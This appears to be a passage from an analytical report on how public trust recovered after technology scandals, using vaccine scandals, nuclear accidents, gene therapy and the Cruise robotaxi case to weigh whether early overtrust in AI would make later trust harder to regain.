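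Polio vaccination, which averaged 42%, fell by an extra 5.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of Islamist support, a measure of how much districts typically differed. Measles vaccination, which averaged 28%, fell by an extra 5.4 points. In districts near the top of the range of Islamist support, vaccination fell by between 23% and 39% relative to districts near the bottom. Before the disclosure, there was no sign that vaccination rates in these districts were diverging. Polio also became more common where support was higher, by 0.83 cases per district per year for each standard deviation, almost as many as the average number of cases.

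Parents seem to have refused vaccines rather than been unable to get them. Vaccination drives were about as frequent in districts with more Islamist support as in those with less, and the sample ends with children born in July 2012, the month a campaign of killing health workers began. Parents in the districts with more support also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor. Vaccination fell about three points further for girls than for boys, as one would expect if some parents believed the rumour that vaccines were meant to sterilise girls.

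The main difficulty is separating the effect of the CIA's deceit from that of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Vaccination fell more where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources than where they followed mainstream Pakistani media. Those media covered the ruse well, so if the facts alone had put parents off, vaccination should have fallen most among their audience. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann treat this evidence as only suggestive, because the survey of media habits dates from 2013, after the scandal, but it suggests that the harm from a scandal depends on whether somebody has a reason to keep using it.

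The effect was smaller for children born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and showing hesitant parents religious rulings in favour of vaccines. The researchers suggest this as one possible reason for the recovery but could not test it. If they are right, distrust eased after about a year because people whom parents already trusted vouched for the vaccine, which a health service suspected of spying could not easily have done itself.

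Overtrust probably does not explain the decline. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann trace the Taliban's campaign against vaccines to the early 2000s, so the scandal confirmed an existing suspicion. Vaccination fell most where Islamist parties had more votes and that suspicion was probably strongest, although votes are only a rough guide to how far parents trusted vaccines. This pattern fits the argument of Slovic's critics that people give more weight to news that matches what they already think.

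The vaccines were safe as far as anyone knows, so the new distrust of them was mistaken. Distrust of the vaccinators was more reasonable, since an ordinary parent could not tell a real campaign from a fake one. In response to protests from American public health deans, the White House announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again, but parents had to trust the government that had deceived them to keep that pledge.

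### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis, to learn how the disease progresses untreated. The men believed that doctors were treating them for "bad blood", but the doctors withheld penicillin, which had become the standard treatment for syphilis by the mid-1940s, and discouraged the men from seeking help elsewhere. Most of the men had died by the time the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

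Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the news led other Black men to avoid doctors. They used national health surveys and death records for people aged 45 to 74, and expected the strongest reaction among those who had most in common with the victims. They therefore measured how the gap between Black men and other groups changed after 1972, and whether it changed more near Tuskegee than far away. This method removes the effects of anything that influenced all Black men equally, or everyone in one state equally.

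After the Tuskegee disclosure, older Black men made 1.29 fewer doctor visits a year for each standard deviation of closeness to Tuskegee, relative to the trend among white men. Relative to Black women, they made 0.97 fewer. These were reductions of 20% to 30%. Black men also became less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, perhaps because they arrived sicker. Their death rate rose by about 3.5% compared with white men and 7% compared with Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, or about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

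A post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?*, objects to the comparison by distance because a circle around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where the health of Black men could have worsened for many other reasons. But Alsan and Wanamaker found similar results when they looked only within the South. They also repeated the analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee, and the real location gave a larger effect than 92% to 98% of them. The post also doubts that Black men would have lost trust while Black women did not, since they presumably talked to each other. If women also lost trust, comparing men with them would understate the effect.

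Kaestner (2024) raised a more serious challenge in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, which reassessed the theory and data. Kaestner concluded that the earlier analysis rested on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that it gave no credible evidence that the disclosure raised Black men's mortality. The 1.4-year figure is therefore too doubtful to use as a measure of the harm a scandal can do. Kaestner still finds it plausible that the Tuskegee study created mistrust of doctors, and the conclusion about mortality doesn't rule out an effect on doctor visits.

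It is also unclear how long any effect lasted. In a 1998 survey, 26 years after the disclosure, Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee were more distrustful of doctors. But a single survey can't show whether that pattern began in 1972 or already existed. Alsan and Wanamaker focus on the short and medium term and say that persistent effects are harder to identify.

The participants in the Tuskegee study overtrusted their doctors because the doctors lied to them. The men in the health surveys were different people. The data don't show that they had overtrusted medicine, and many had lived through segregated hospitals. One result suggests that well-founded trust offered some protection. In an early draft, Alsan and Wanamaker reported that Black people with more experience of medical care, including veterans and women, seemed less affected by the news of the study. This matches the experiments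 in which a good record reduced the damage from a later breach of trust, though veterans differ from other men in more than their contact with doctors.

### Forced injections in Central Africa

The longest-lasting effect comes from campaigns in which trust played almost no part. Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams travelled through Cameroon and what are now Chad, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by the tsetse fly. They forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to be examined and injected. One of the drugs, atoxyl, contained arsenic and damaged the sight of up to 20% of patients. A later one, Lomidine, could cause gangrene and death, and it didn't prevent the disease, though doctors had believed it did. For many villagers, this was their first experience of modern medicine.

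In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) used military archives to work out how many years colonial medical teams had visited each area. They compared these figures with health surveys from 1994 to 2014, about 40 to 60 years after the campaigns ended. The surveys recorded which of nine vaccine doses young children had received, and whether adults agreed to a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV.

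Places with 15 years of visits had vaccination rates 5.8 percentage points lower than places the teams never visited, against an average of 53%. Refusals of the blood test were 5.4 points higher. That is a large difference given that only 4.8% of people refused overall, though the great majority in these countries agreed to the test. Refusal is an imperfect measure of distrust because some people may fear the result, but the pattern was similar for anaemia, which is much less frightening than HIV.

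Lowes and Montero had no measurements from before the campaigns, so they couldn't compare changes over time. The teams may have visited places that already differed in ways that affect health care today. To address this, Lowes and Montero used how much better the soil suits cassava than millet, which should have influenced where the teams went without affecting trust in medicine by itself. Women soaked cassava in water where tsetse flies lived, and colonial officials had noticed that sleeping sickness was common where people grew it. Using only the differences in visits that soil predicts, Lowes and Montero estimate that 15 years of visits raised refusals by 8.2 points and lowered vaccination by about 12.5 points, though the vaccination estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

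Cameroon offers a check on this method because Britain ruled a strip of the country and ran no such campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, areas with soil suited to cassava had lower vaccination rates and more refusals on the French side, but not on the British side. If the crop itself had made people avoid medicine, the same pattern should have appeared on both sides.

The distrust was also quite specific to medicine. People from heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, the police and parliament as much as anyone else did. World Bank health projects received worse ratings in those areas, but other projects did not. Clinics were just as common there, but people were less likely to have visited one in the past year, so the hot stove effect could help explain why the distrust survived. Parents may also have passed it on. In Cameroon, what had happened to a person's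 own ethnic group predicted refusals about twice as strongly as what had happened to other groups nearby, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

Central Africa shows that distrust of a technology can last for generations after the harmful version is gone. But people injected at gunpoint are relying on medicine without trusting it, so the case provides little evidence about overtrust. The closest equivalent in AI would be an employer or government that makes people depend on a harmful system.

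### The Cutter incident

In 1954, when Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was still being tested, between 55% and 61% of people in the groups compared in Gallup's *New Vaccines Not Wildly Popular* were willing to take it. In April 1955, researchers announced that the trial had succeeded, and the US government licensed the vaccine within hours. That month, 84% of Americans said they planned to have their child vaccinated, according to Marist Poll. Part of the increase may be because the second question asked about children.

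Within weeks, children who had received vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, began to develop polio because the company had failed to kill all the virus. About 120,000 contaminated doses left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The virus also spread from vaccinated children to people around them. Of the 260 polio cases that government disease investigators reviewed, only 94 were in people who had received the vaccine.

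Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27, and the surgeon general halted all polio vaccination on May 8. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* recounts that investigators had by then traced the infections to Cutter, and that vaccination with other companies' products resumed from May 13. By 1961, more than 85% of American schoolchildren aged 5 to 14 had received all three doses, according to the magazine Distillations. Reported polio cases fell from an average of more than 16,000 a year before the vaccine to about 1,000 by 1962.

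Historical accounts differ on how much trust fell in between. Roos, writing for History.com, says the incident undermined faith in the vaccine. The historian David Oshinsky, quoted in PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago*, says it did little to reduce Americans' enthusiasm. Both could be right, because a figure from 1961 would not show a sharp drop that lasted a year or two. In the recovery equation, the final level *L* was high, but the low point *F* and the speed of recovery are unknown. There is also no comparison group. Idaho, where vaccine-associated infections accounted for 84 of the 88 polio cases that spring, might have vaccinated fewer children afterwards than states that never received Cutter's vaccine, and the national figure would not show the difference.

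Several differences could explain why polio vaccination recovered so well. Trust is harder to repair after deceit than after error, and Cutter's failure was mostly an error. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book, attributes it partly to manufacturers not fully understanding how to inactivate the virus. Investigators quickly traced the fault to a single company, so parents had good reason to keep trusting the other companies' vaccines. The government then tightened its safety controls, and the health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health left their posts.

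Parents also had an unusually strong reason to come back to the vaccine. The United States had 58,000 polio cases in 1952, and a family that refused the vaccine remained exposed to a disease it feared. As cases fell, even people who had stayed away could see that the vaccine worked, which weakens the hot stove effect. Oshinsky adds that Americans had more faith in medical authorities in 1955 than after Vietnam and Watergate. These conditions were all present at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. An AI product that people could easily do without might regain trust much more slowly after an equally honest mistake.

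Trust in the vaccine's makers may have suffered more than trust in the vaccine. The review article *Vaccine Hesitancy* says the incident laid the groundwork for distrust of the pharmaceutical industry. This is a historical judgement, not a measurement, but it is compatible with high vaccination rates, because a parent may distrust drug companies but fear polio more.

### Overtrust before the scandal

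Of the four cases, Cutter most closely matches the order of events in the claim. Americans were eager for a vaccine whose manufacture was less reliable than they thought, a scandal followed, and the government and manufacturers then fixed the fault. People were right to trust the vaccine in principle, since the trial had shown that it worked, but they trusted the doses on sale too much. If early overtrust reliably made later trust much harder to earn, vaccination should have struggled for years, but the 1961 figure shows no sign of that.

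This is evidence against a strong version of the claim, but a more cautious American public might still have vaccinated its children sooner. Britain is a possible comparison because its authorities were warier. According to *‘A matter of commonsense’* (Millward, 2017), they halted their own trials in the summer of 1955 and sent investigators to the United States. The investigators blamed a manufacturing error, and the trials restarted later that year. The government still refused to use the American vaccine, even though the risk was low, because it expected a British version to be safer and wanted to protect British manufacturers.

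When registration opened in 1956, parents signed up only about 29% of eligible children. Yet by the summer of 1957 the British press was attacking the government for having too little vaccine. During a polio epidemic in Coventry, only 6,000 of the city's 11,000 registered children had received any. Official caution, partly a response to Cutter, had by then left children unprotected even though their parents wanted the vaccine. The low registration in 1956 can't show whether a wary start helped or hurt public trust, because Britain had a different product and a less established programme, and Millward doesn't attribute the figure to Cutter.

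## Nuclear power and gene therapy after their accidents

Polio vaccination recovered within six years of the Cutter incident, but people who fear a lasting backlash usually cite other technologies. In The Manila Times in 2026, Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, warned AI companies that distrust in a crisis can bring down a whole technology, and gave the example of Germany, which closed its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Writers on medicine tell a similar story about gene therapy, which stalled after a volunteer died in 1999. Both technologies suffered long setbacks, but American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the first of the famous accidents, and early gene therapy had technical faults that more trust wouldn't have fixed.

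### American opinion after three accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent harm to anyone's health. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* uses Harris polls to track support for building more nuclear plants. Supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident, by one point just afterwards, and by 19 points in August. Opponents moved ahead for a while in the autumn, around the time a commission reported on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led by 12 points, having regained a little under half of the lead they lost just after the accident.

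Americans seem to have considered nuclear plants about as safe after the Three Mile Island accident as before it. In October 1978, 64% called them very or somewhat safe, and 67% did so the week after the accident. But consistent majorities accused Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, of concealing the danger. That suggests the accident hurt trust in the operator more than trust in the technology, although the polls don't show what people thought of the company beforehand.

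In October 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, Americans already opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, and the figures barely moved afterward. A wary public may react less to an accident, but it doesn't necessarily become more trusting later. In March 2026, 53% of Americans still opposed a plant in their area, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

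The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far worse. It spread radioactive material across Europe, and the Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. *Poll: Support for new nuclear plants drops*, a CBS News analysis (Dutton, De Pinto et al., 2011), reports that American approval of new plants was 69% in 1977 and 34% after Chernobyl. By 2008 it had risen to 57%.

The two accidents may not explain the whole drop, because opinion had nine years to change between those first two polls. The sociologist Eugene Rosa (2001) wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Three Mile Island made Americans ambivalent and that Chernobyl then turned a large majority against nuclear power. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports that Rosa linked much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1980s and thought Chernobyl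 had little effect. Bisconti's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021) argues that support fell mainly because the energy crisis passed and people saw no need for new plants. Bisconti has worked for the nuclear industry, which has an interest in playing down the accidents, but the importance of need recurs in the later polls.

How long public support for nuclear power appears to have taken to recover depends on what pollsters asked. In 1999, only 26% of Americans favoured building more plants in a poll that Rosa cites, while 45% supported using nuclear power in an Associated Press poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. People can accept the plants they already depend on without wanting more.

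In the CBS poll, American approval of new plants fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Support for the broader idea of using nuclear energy fell from a record 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts it back at 61% in 2025. The final level *L* in the recovery equation therefore seems not to have fallen, though recovery took 14 years. Even the delay may have had little to do with Fukushima. Supporters still outnumbered opponents in 2015, and Gallup notes that petrol was cheap when support reached its low in 2016, so people probably worried less about energy.

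### Reactor orders that had already dried up

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, add that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. About 40% of all the cancellations came before 1979, so the Three Mile Island accident can't have caused those.

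The main problem was that utilities had planned for more demand than they got. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, but by the late 1970s it was growing by only about 3%. Utilities usually want 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35%. Reactors were also getting more expensive and slower to build. The average construction time rose from about seven years in 1970 to twelve at the end of the decade, just as interest rates climbed towards 20%. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without a comparable accident.

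Three Mile Island may still help explain why orders didn't return. New safety rules added to the cost of plants already under construction, though Koomey and Hultman think some tightening was justified. They believe the accident did lasting damage to the industry's credibility, largely because the industry had assured Americans that nothing like it could happen. That is close to the sequence in the claim about overtrust. But they think the other factors together had a larger effect on new orders, and they doubt anyone will ever know exactly how much each factor contributed.

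Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, make a stronger case for the effect of Chernobyl. They counted operating reactors in 34 countries and found that growth dropped abruptly after 1986. Democracies added between 0.7 and 1.2 fewer reactors per country per year than before, while other countries added at most 0.3 fewer. But a reactor that opened in 1987 was often ordered a decade or more earlier. The American fleet was bound to stop growing at about that time, because nobody had ordered a reactor since 1978. Another analysis, *how we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power*, attributes the same halt to Three Mile Island. The halt may instead be due to orders drying up in the mid-1970s, before either accident.

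Makarin and colleagues make a more convincing case that a technology's rivals can exploit an accident. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they received more money from fossil-fuel companies, especially if the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. As with the CIA's fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan, the harm seems to have depended partly on who had a reason to keep bringing up the scandal.

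The same study found that building fewer new reactors led democracies to keep old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and those reactors had more accidents. Distrust of a whole technology can therefore leave people relying on its least safe versions.

### The German phase-out

Three Mile Island's effect on public opinion varied widely abroad. Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world* reports that opposition to nuclear power rose substantially in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, fell in France. Chernobyl affected German opinion more. The German Federal Environment Ministry's *FORSA survey* reports that two decades after Chernobyl, 70% of Germans polled thought the risk of a nuclear accident was too high, and only 18% wholly opposed closing the plants. The ministry supported closure, but a majority that large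 is hard to dismiss.

Germany had planned to phase out nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. According to OSW, a Polish research centre, the last plant was due to close at the beginning of the 2020s, but in autumn 2010 a new government postponed this to the 2030s. After Fukushima a few months later, 75% of Germans wanted to abandon nuclear power as soon as possible. The government took seven of the oldest reactors offline within days and set a final date of 2022, roughly the original timetable. Woods's example therefore shows that an accident can reverse a recent decision, which is a smaller effect than destroying a healthy industry.

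Public support for the phase-out later fell too. In May 2021, the polling institute IfD Allensbach (2021) found that 56% of Germans still thought the decision was right. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared, only 15% wanted the last three reactors to close on schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *Wide public support for keeping German reactors online, say polls*. They closed in 2023 anyway. Shelton's *German poll* (2025) reports a poll in which 55% favoured a return to nuclear power. SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 53% called the phase-out wrong and 40% right.

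German opinion reversed about 11 years after Fukushima, during an energy crisis unrelated to reactor safety. The change may reflect a greater willingness to rely on nuclear power more than a recovery of trust in it. In the 2026 survey, 54% of Germans feared the unsolved problem of nuclear waste, and only 39% wanted nuclear power in the future electricity mix, compared with 62% for solar.

In the survey, 60% of Germans aged 70 or over thought the phase-out was wrong, compared with 38% of those under 30. The generation that lived through Chernobyl as adults is now less hostile to nuclear power, although older and younger Germans also differ in their politics. This casts doubt on the idea that distrust fades as people who remember a disaster die.

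Austria is a rough substitute for the missing comparison group, a country that never came to depend on nuclear power. Only 12% of Austrians want nuclear power in their electricity mix, and 76% are glad to do without it. This doesn't fit the idea that early caution protects later trust, which would make Austrians more open to modern reactors than Germans are. Austria also received more fallout from Chernobyl, so the comparison is far from perfect. The result still fits the hot stove effect, because people who have never used a technology don't get to see it working.

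The Japanese figures on Three Mile Island show only how people reacted to a distant accident. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and has since restarted some, but the pace of restarts is a poor guide to public trust because it also depends on regulators and courts. In Europe, governments are turning back towards nuclear power. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that parties favouring nuclear power have just won an election in Spain, and treats Germany as the main open question.

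### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving patients working copies of a faulty gene, often inside a modified virus. Researchers began the first trial in 1990. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager with a rare liver disorder, became the 18th person to receive the virus in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Distillations reports that earlier participants had developed flu-like symptoms, but Gelsinger was disoriented and jaundiced within a day. His kidneys, liver and lungs failed, and doctors took him off life support four days after the injection.

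The death became a scandal because of what investigators learned about the trial. According to an online biography, *Jesse Gelsinger*, the university had not reported serious side effects in two patients, and the consent documents did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. The university disputed the findings, but it and a partner hospital each agreed to pay the government more than $500,000. James Wilson, whose laboratory developed the therapy, also had a financial interest in a company commercialising such viruses, according to WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*. Scientific American recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited repeated and deliberate violations of the trial's rules and barred Wilson from human trials for at least five years.

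The field then shrank. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* says that public and private funding dried up and that the FDA demanded closer monitoring of trials. The agency didn't approve its first gene therapy until the end of 2017, according to PLOS Blogs' *Gene Therapy Update* (2019). Progress was faster after that. Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* reports nine approved therapies worldwide, more than 200 in advanced trials, and billions of dollars a year in funding.

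The treatments were dangerous, which also accounts for part of the 18-year delay. In 2002, a child who had received gene therapy for an inherited immune deficiency developed leukaemia, and a second child in the same trial developed it the next year. The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* adds that researchers halted a promising haemophilia trial because of apparent immune reactions. The children with leukaemia had received a different kind of virus from Gelsinger's, so complete honesty in the Pennsylvania trial wouldn't have protected them.

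Wilson has said the field was heading for a difficult time anyway. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, but the leukaemia cases support the point. Recovery also depended on better technology. Researchers rebuilt the viruses that carry the genes, and Scientific American's *Tribulations of a Trial* reports that Wilson's laboratory identified 120 new viruses and sent them to 700 investigators. This work may account for much of the delay. The scandal could have lengthened the delay by driving away money, or shortened it by forcing researchers to look for safer viruses sooner.

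One account, the Daily Pennsylvanian's *Gene therapy after setbacks projects move on* (2005), attributes gene therapy's big drop-off after Gelsinger's death partly to hype and heavy investment. It quotes the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who pointed out that dozens of people died in the early days of organ transplantation, when less money was at stake. This is a reasonable explanation for the size of the drop, but it doesn't show that hype left the field worse off than a slow start would have, since the hype also attracted the money for much of the early research.

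The people who withdrew from gene therapy were mostly regulators, funders and investors. They could read trial results and judge whether the new viruses were safer, which ordinary users usually can't do. A handful of researchers kept working, so evidence accumulated while almost everyone else stayed away.

### The scandals that people forget

Nuclear power and gene therapy are famous partly because their troubles lasted. Suppose 10 out of every 100 technological scandals do lasting damage, and historians write about nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Half of the scandals in their books will then have done lasting damage, so a reader who relies on the books will think such damage is five times as common as it is.

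*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies of how accidents affected nuclear policy and construction, even though the accidents are well known. Several causes coincided in each case, and three major accidents are too few to separate their effects. None of the nuclear or gene therapy evidence compares people who overtrusted the technology with similar people who didn't.

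Public support for offshore oil drilling recovered quickly after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010, an explosion on the rig killed 11 workers and began an enormous oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico. Support dropped, but by March 2011 it had reached a new high of 67% among likely voters, according to Rasmussen Reports' *40% Still Support New Nuclear Plants in U.S., 38% Oppose* (2011), which attributes the rise to soaring petrol prices. Gallup's figure for all adults that year was 60%. By 2025, Gallup's figure had fallen to 50% without another American spill on that scale, so opinion can drift by ten points for reasons unrelated to any scandal.

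## Self-driving cars after fatal crashes and the Cruise scandal

Self-driving cars are the closest real test of the claim about early overtrust. These AI products killed people early on, and some now appear to be much safer than human drivers. Their makers also promised a lot. In early 2019, General Motors (GM) planned to open a driverless taxi service in an American city that year, according to Insurance Journal, but its subsidiary Cruise didn't start one in San Francisco until 2022.

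### Fear of riding, 2016 to 2025

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed American drivers since 2016 about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. The table shows how many said they would be afraid to ride in one.

| When AAA asked | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
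| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber halted its tests there and in three other cities, as Korosec (2018) reports in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. A few weeks later, AAA found that fear of self-driving cars had risen by ten points since December. Chance can easily produce a difference of four points between two surveys of about 1,000 people each, but not ten. Herzberg's death may not account for the whole rise, because a Tesla driver also died in a crash in California that March (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018).

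The rise mostly returned fear to its earlier level. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) put fear at 78% a year before the crash. The share of drivers who said they would trust a self-driving car to take them around town was 20% in 2016 (*Most Americans are afraid of self-driving cars*, The Christian Science Monitor) and 20% again after Herzberg's death. The crash seems to have ended a brief period of growing confidence without making Americans more distrustful than they had been two years earlier.

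These figures also make it hard to say that the American public ever overtrusted self-driving cars. Most drivers were afraid of the cars while the cars were unreliable. Some groups were more confident than others, however. The share of millennials who were afraid rose from 49% to 64% in response to the events of that spring, the largest increase of any generation, but millennials were still less afraid than drivers as a whole.

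The later surveys are harder to compare with the early ones. In April 2018, 7% of drivers were unsure how they felt. That share was 25% by 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and 26% by 2025, according to KQAK's *Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*. AAA probably changed the answer options or the way it asked the question. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of drivers who were afraid fell from 73% to 61%, and the share who would trust the car fell from 20% to 13%. Making it easier to answer "unsure" could have reduced both shares, and could also explain part of the low figure for 2022.

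Comparisons between neighbouring years are safer. AAA usually runs the survey around the start of the year, so the 2023 figure of 68% afraid to ride in a self-driving car probably dates from before the Cruise scandal that October. The next figure was 66%, so the survey shows no national rise in fear after the scandal.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by putting the same ones each year to licensed drivers with at least some familiarity with automation. Their comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined over the six years, even as robotaxis spread to more cities. Their comfort with automated trains and subways grew, as did their trust in systems that assist a human driver, so their growing wariness of self-driving cars did not extend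 to automation in general.

### What Cruise did

Cruise and its rival Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to The Frisc, a local news site, by spring 2023 each company had driven a million driverless miles without a collision that caused serious injury. Cruise announced that its cars caused 92% fewer collisions than human drivers working for a GM ride-hailing service.

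Phil Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, compared such announcements to setting a record pace for the first mile of a marathon and then declaring victory. Federal regulators want at least 300 million miles of driving before they estimate a vehicle's death rate. Cruise and Waymo had about five million each, including tests with a human behind the wheel.

That summer, a California commission had to decide whether both companies could sell unlimited rides in the city. San Francisco's fire chief testified that the cars weren't ready and cited 34 incidents. Firefighters had complained of robotaxis that blocked fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. The commission still approved the expansion on 10 August. The city's transport agency counted about 200 incidents that month, the peak for the year. The commission seems more likely to have overtrusted robotaxis than the city's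 residents, about half of whom opposed them.

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in downtown San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged her 20 feet. The dragging was a failure of competence. Cruise added a failure of integrity by not giving regulators the full video of it, which The Frisc describes as the final straw for regulators. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permit, ending its 16 months of service in the city.

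The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. The injured woman received more than $8 million in a settlement. GM, which had invested $10 billion in Cruise over a decade, took control of the company and replaced its leaders, but stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Because Cruise never had a chance to win back passengers with a better car, nobody knows whether they would have trusted one.

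Waymo kept its permit, and state regulators soon allowed it to expand into Los Angeles and San Mateo counties. The great majority of public comments on the expansion were positive. Regulators blamed Cruise, which had withheld the video, but not Waymo. This fits the experiment in which people generalised less from a brand's scandal than from an algorithm's, since Cruise lost its permit largely because of what its managers did. Waymo had also been more careful. In mid-2024 it had only about 200 cars on the streets each day, although its permit set no limit.

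### San Francisco changes its mind

*Autonomous Vehicle Support* (GrowSF, 2025) compares the results of two polls on whether driverless cars should be allowed to carry passengers in San Francisco. GrowSF, a political group that recommends candidates to the city's voters, commissioned both polls.

| Response | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
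| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. With samples of 458 and 802 voters, chance could account for a difference of about six points, so opinion clearly changed.

GrowSF favours the technology industry and, in its *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023), urged the city to welcome more technology companies. But the same polling firm ran both surveys, and the question was neutral, so GrowSF's views probably affect its interpretation more than its numbers. GrowSF says, for instance, that the cars' performance won over their most vocal critics, but the polls can't show this because they didn't survey the same people each time.

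The poll dates are a bigger problem for measuring recovery from the scandal. The 2023 survey took place on 16–21 September, before the collision. Support may have dropped further in October, in which case the recovery was larger than 23 points. However, September came just after the worst month for odd incidents, so support may already have been unusually low. In the recovery equation, San Francisco's *L* is higher than the level just before the scandal, but nobody measured *F*.

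A San Francisco Chronicle poll in 2026 suggests that the improvement lasted. Of 1,077 registered voters, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to the Chronicle's article, which Mass Transit republished. Unlike GrowSF, the Chronicle offered people a middle answer, so the drop from 67% to 42% doesn't mean that support fell. In both polls, favourable views outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 2.3 to 1.

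### Why the city and the country differ

Part of the gap between San Francisco and the rest of the country comes from how the polls worded their questions. GrowSF asked whether the city should allow driverless cars, while AAA asked whether people would be afraid to ride in one. A voter could support allowing them and still be too nervous to get in. AAA also asked about self-driving vehicles in general, whereas San Franciscans were probably thinking of Waymo, and someone who fears an unknown self-driving car may still trust a particular company's.

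Experience plausibly explains some of the rest. According to *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car as of February 2026, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable doing so. Of those who had ridden in one, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. A larger survey by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas found that past riders were also about three times as likely to feel comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car.

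These comparisons exaggerate the effect of riding, because confident people are more likely to try a robotaxi. But even if riding caused the entire difference, it could hardly have changed national opinion. If 5% of adults became 35 points more likely to feel very comfortable, the national figure would rise by less than two points. Most other Americans learn about robotaxis from the news, which reports crashes but not uneventful trips, and people too frightened to ride miss the evidence that might reassure them.

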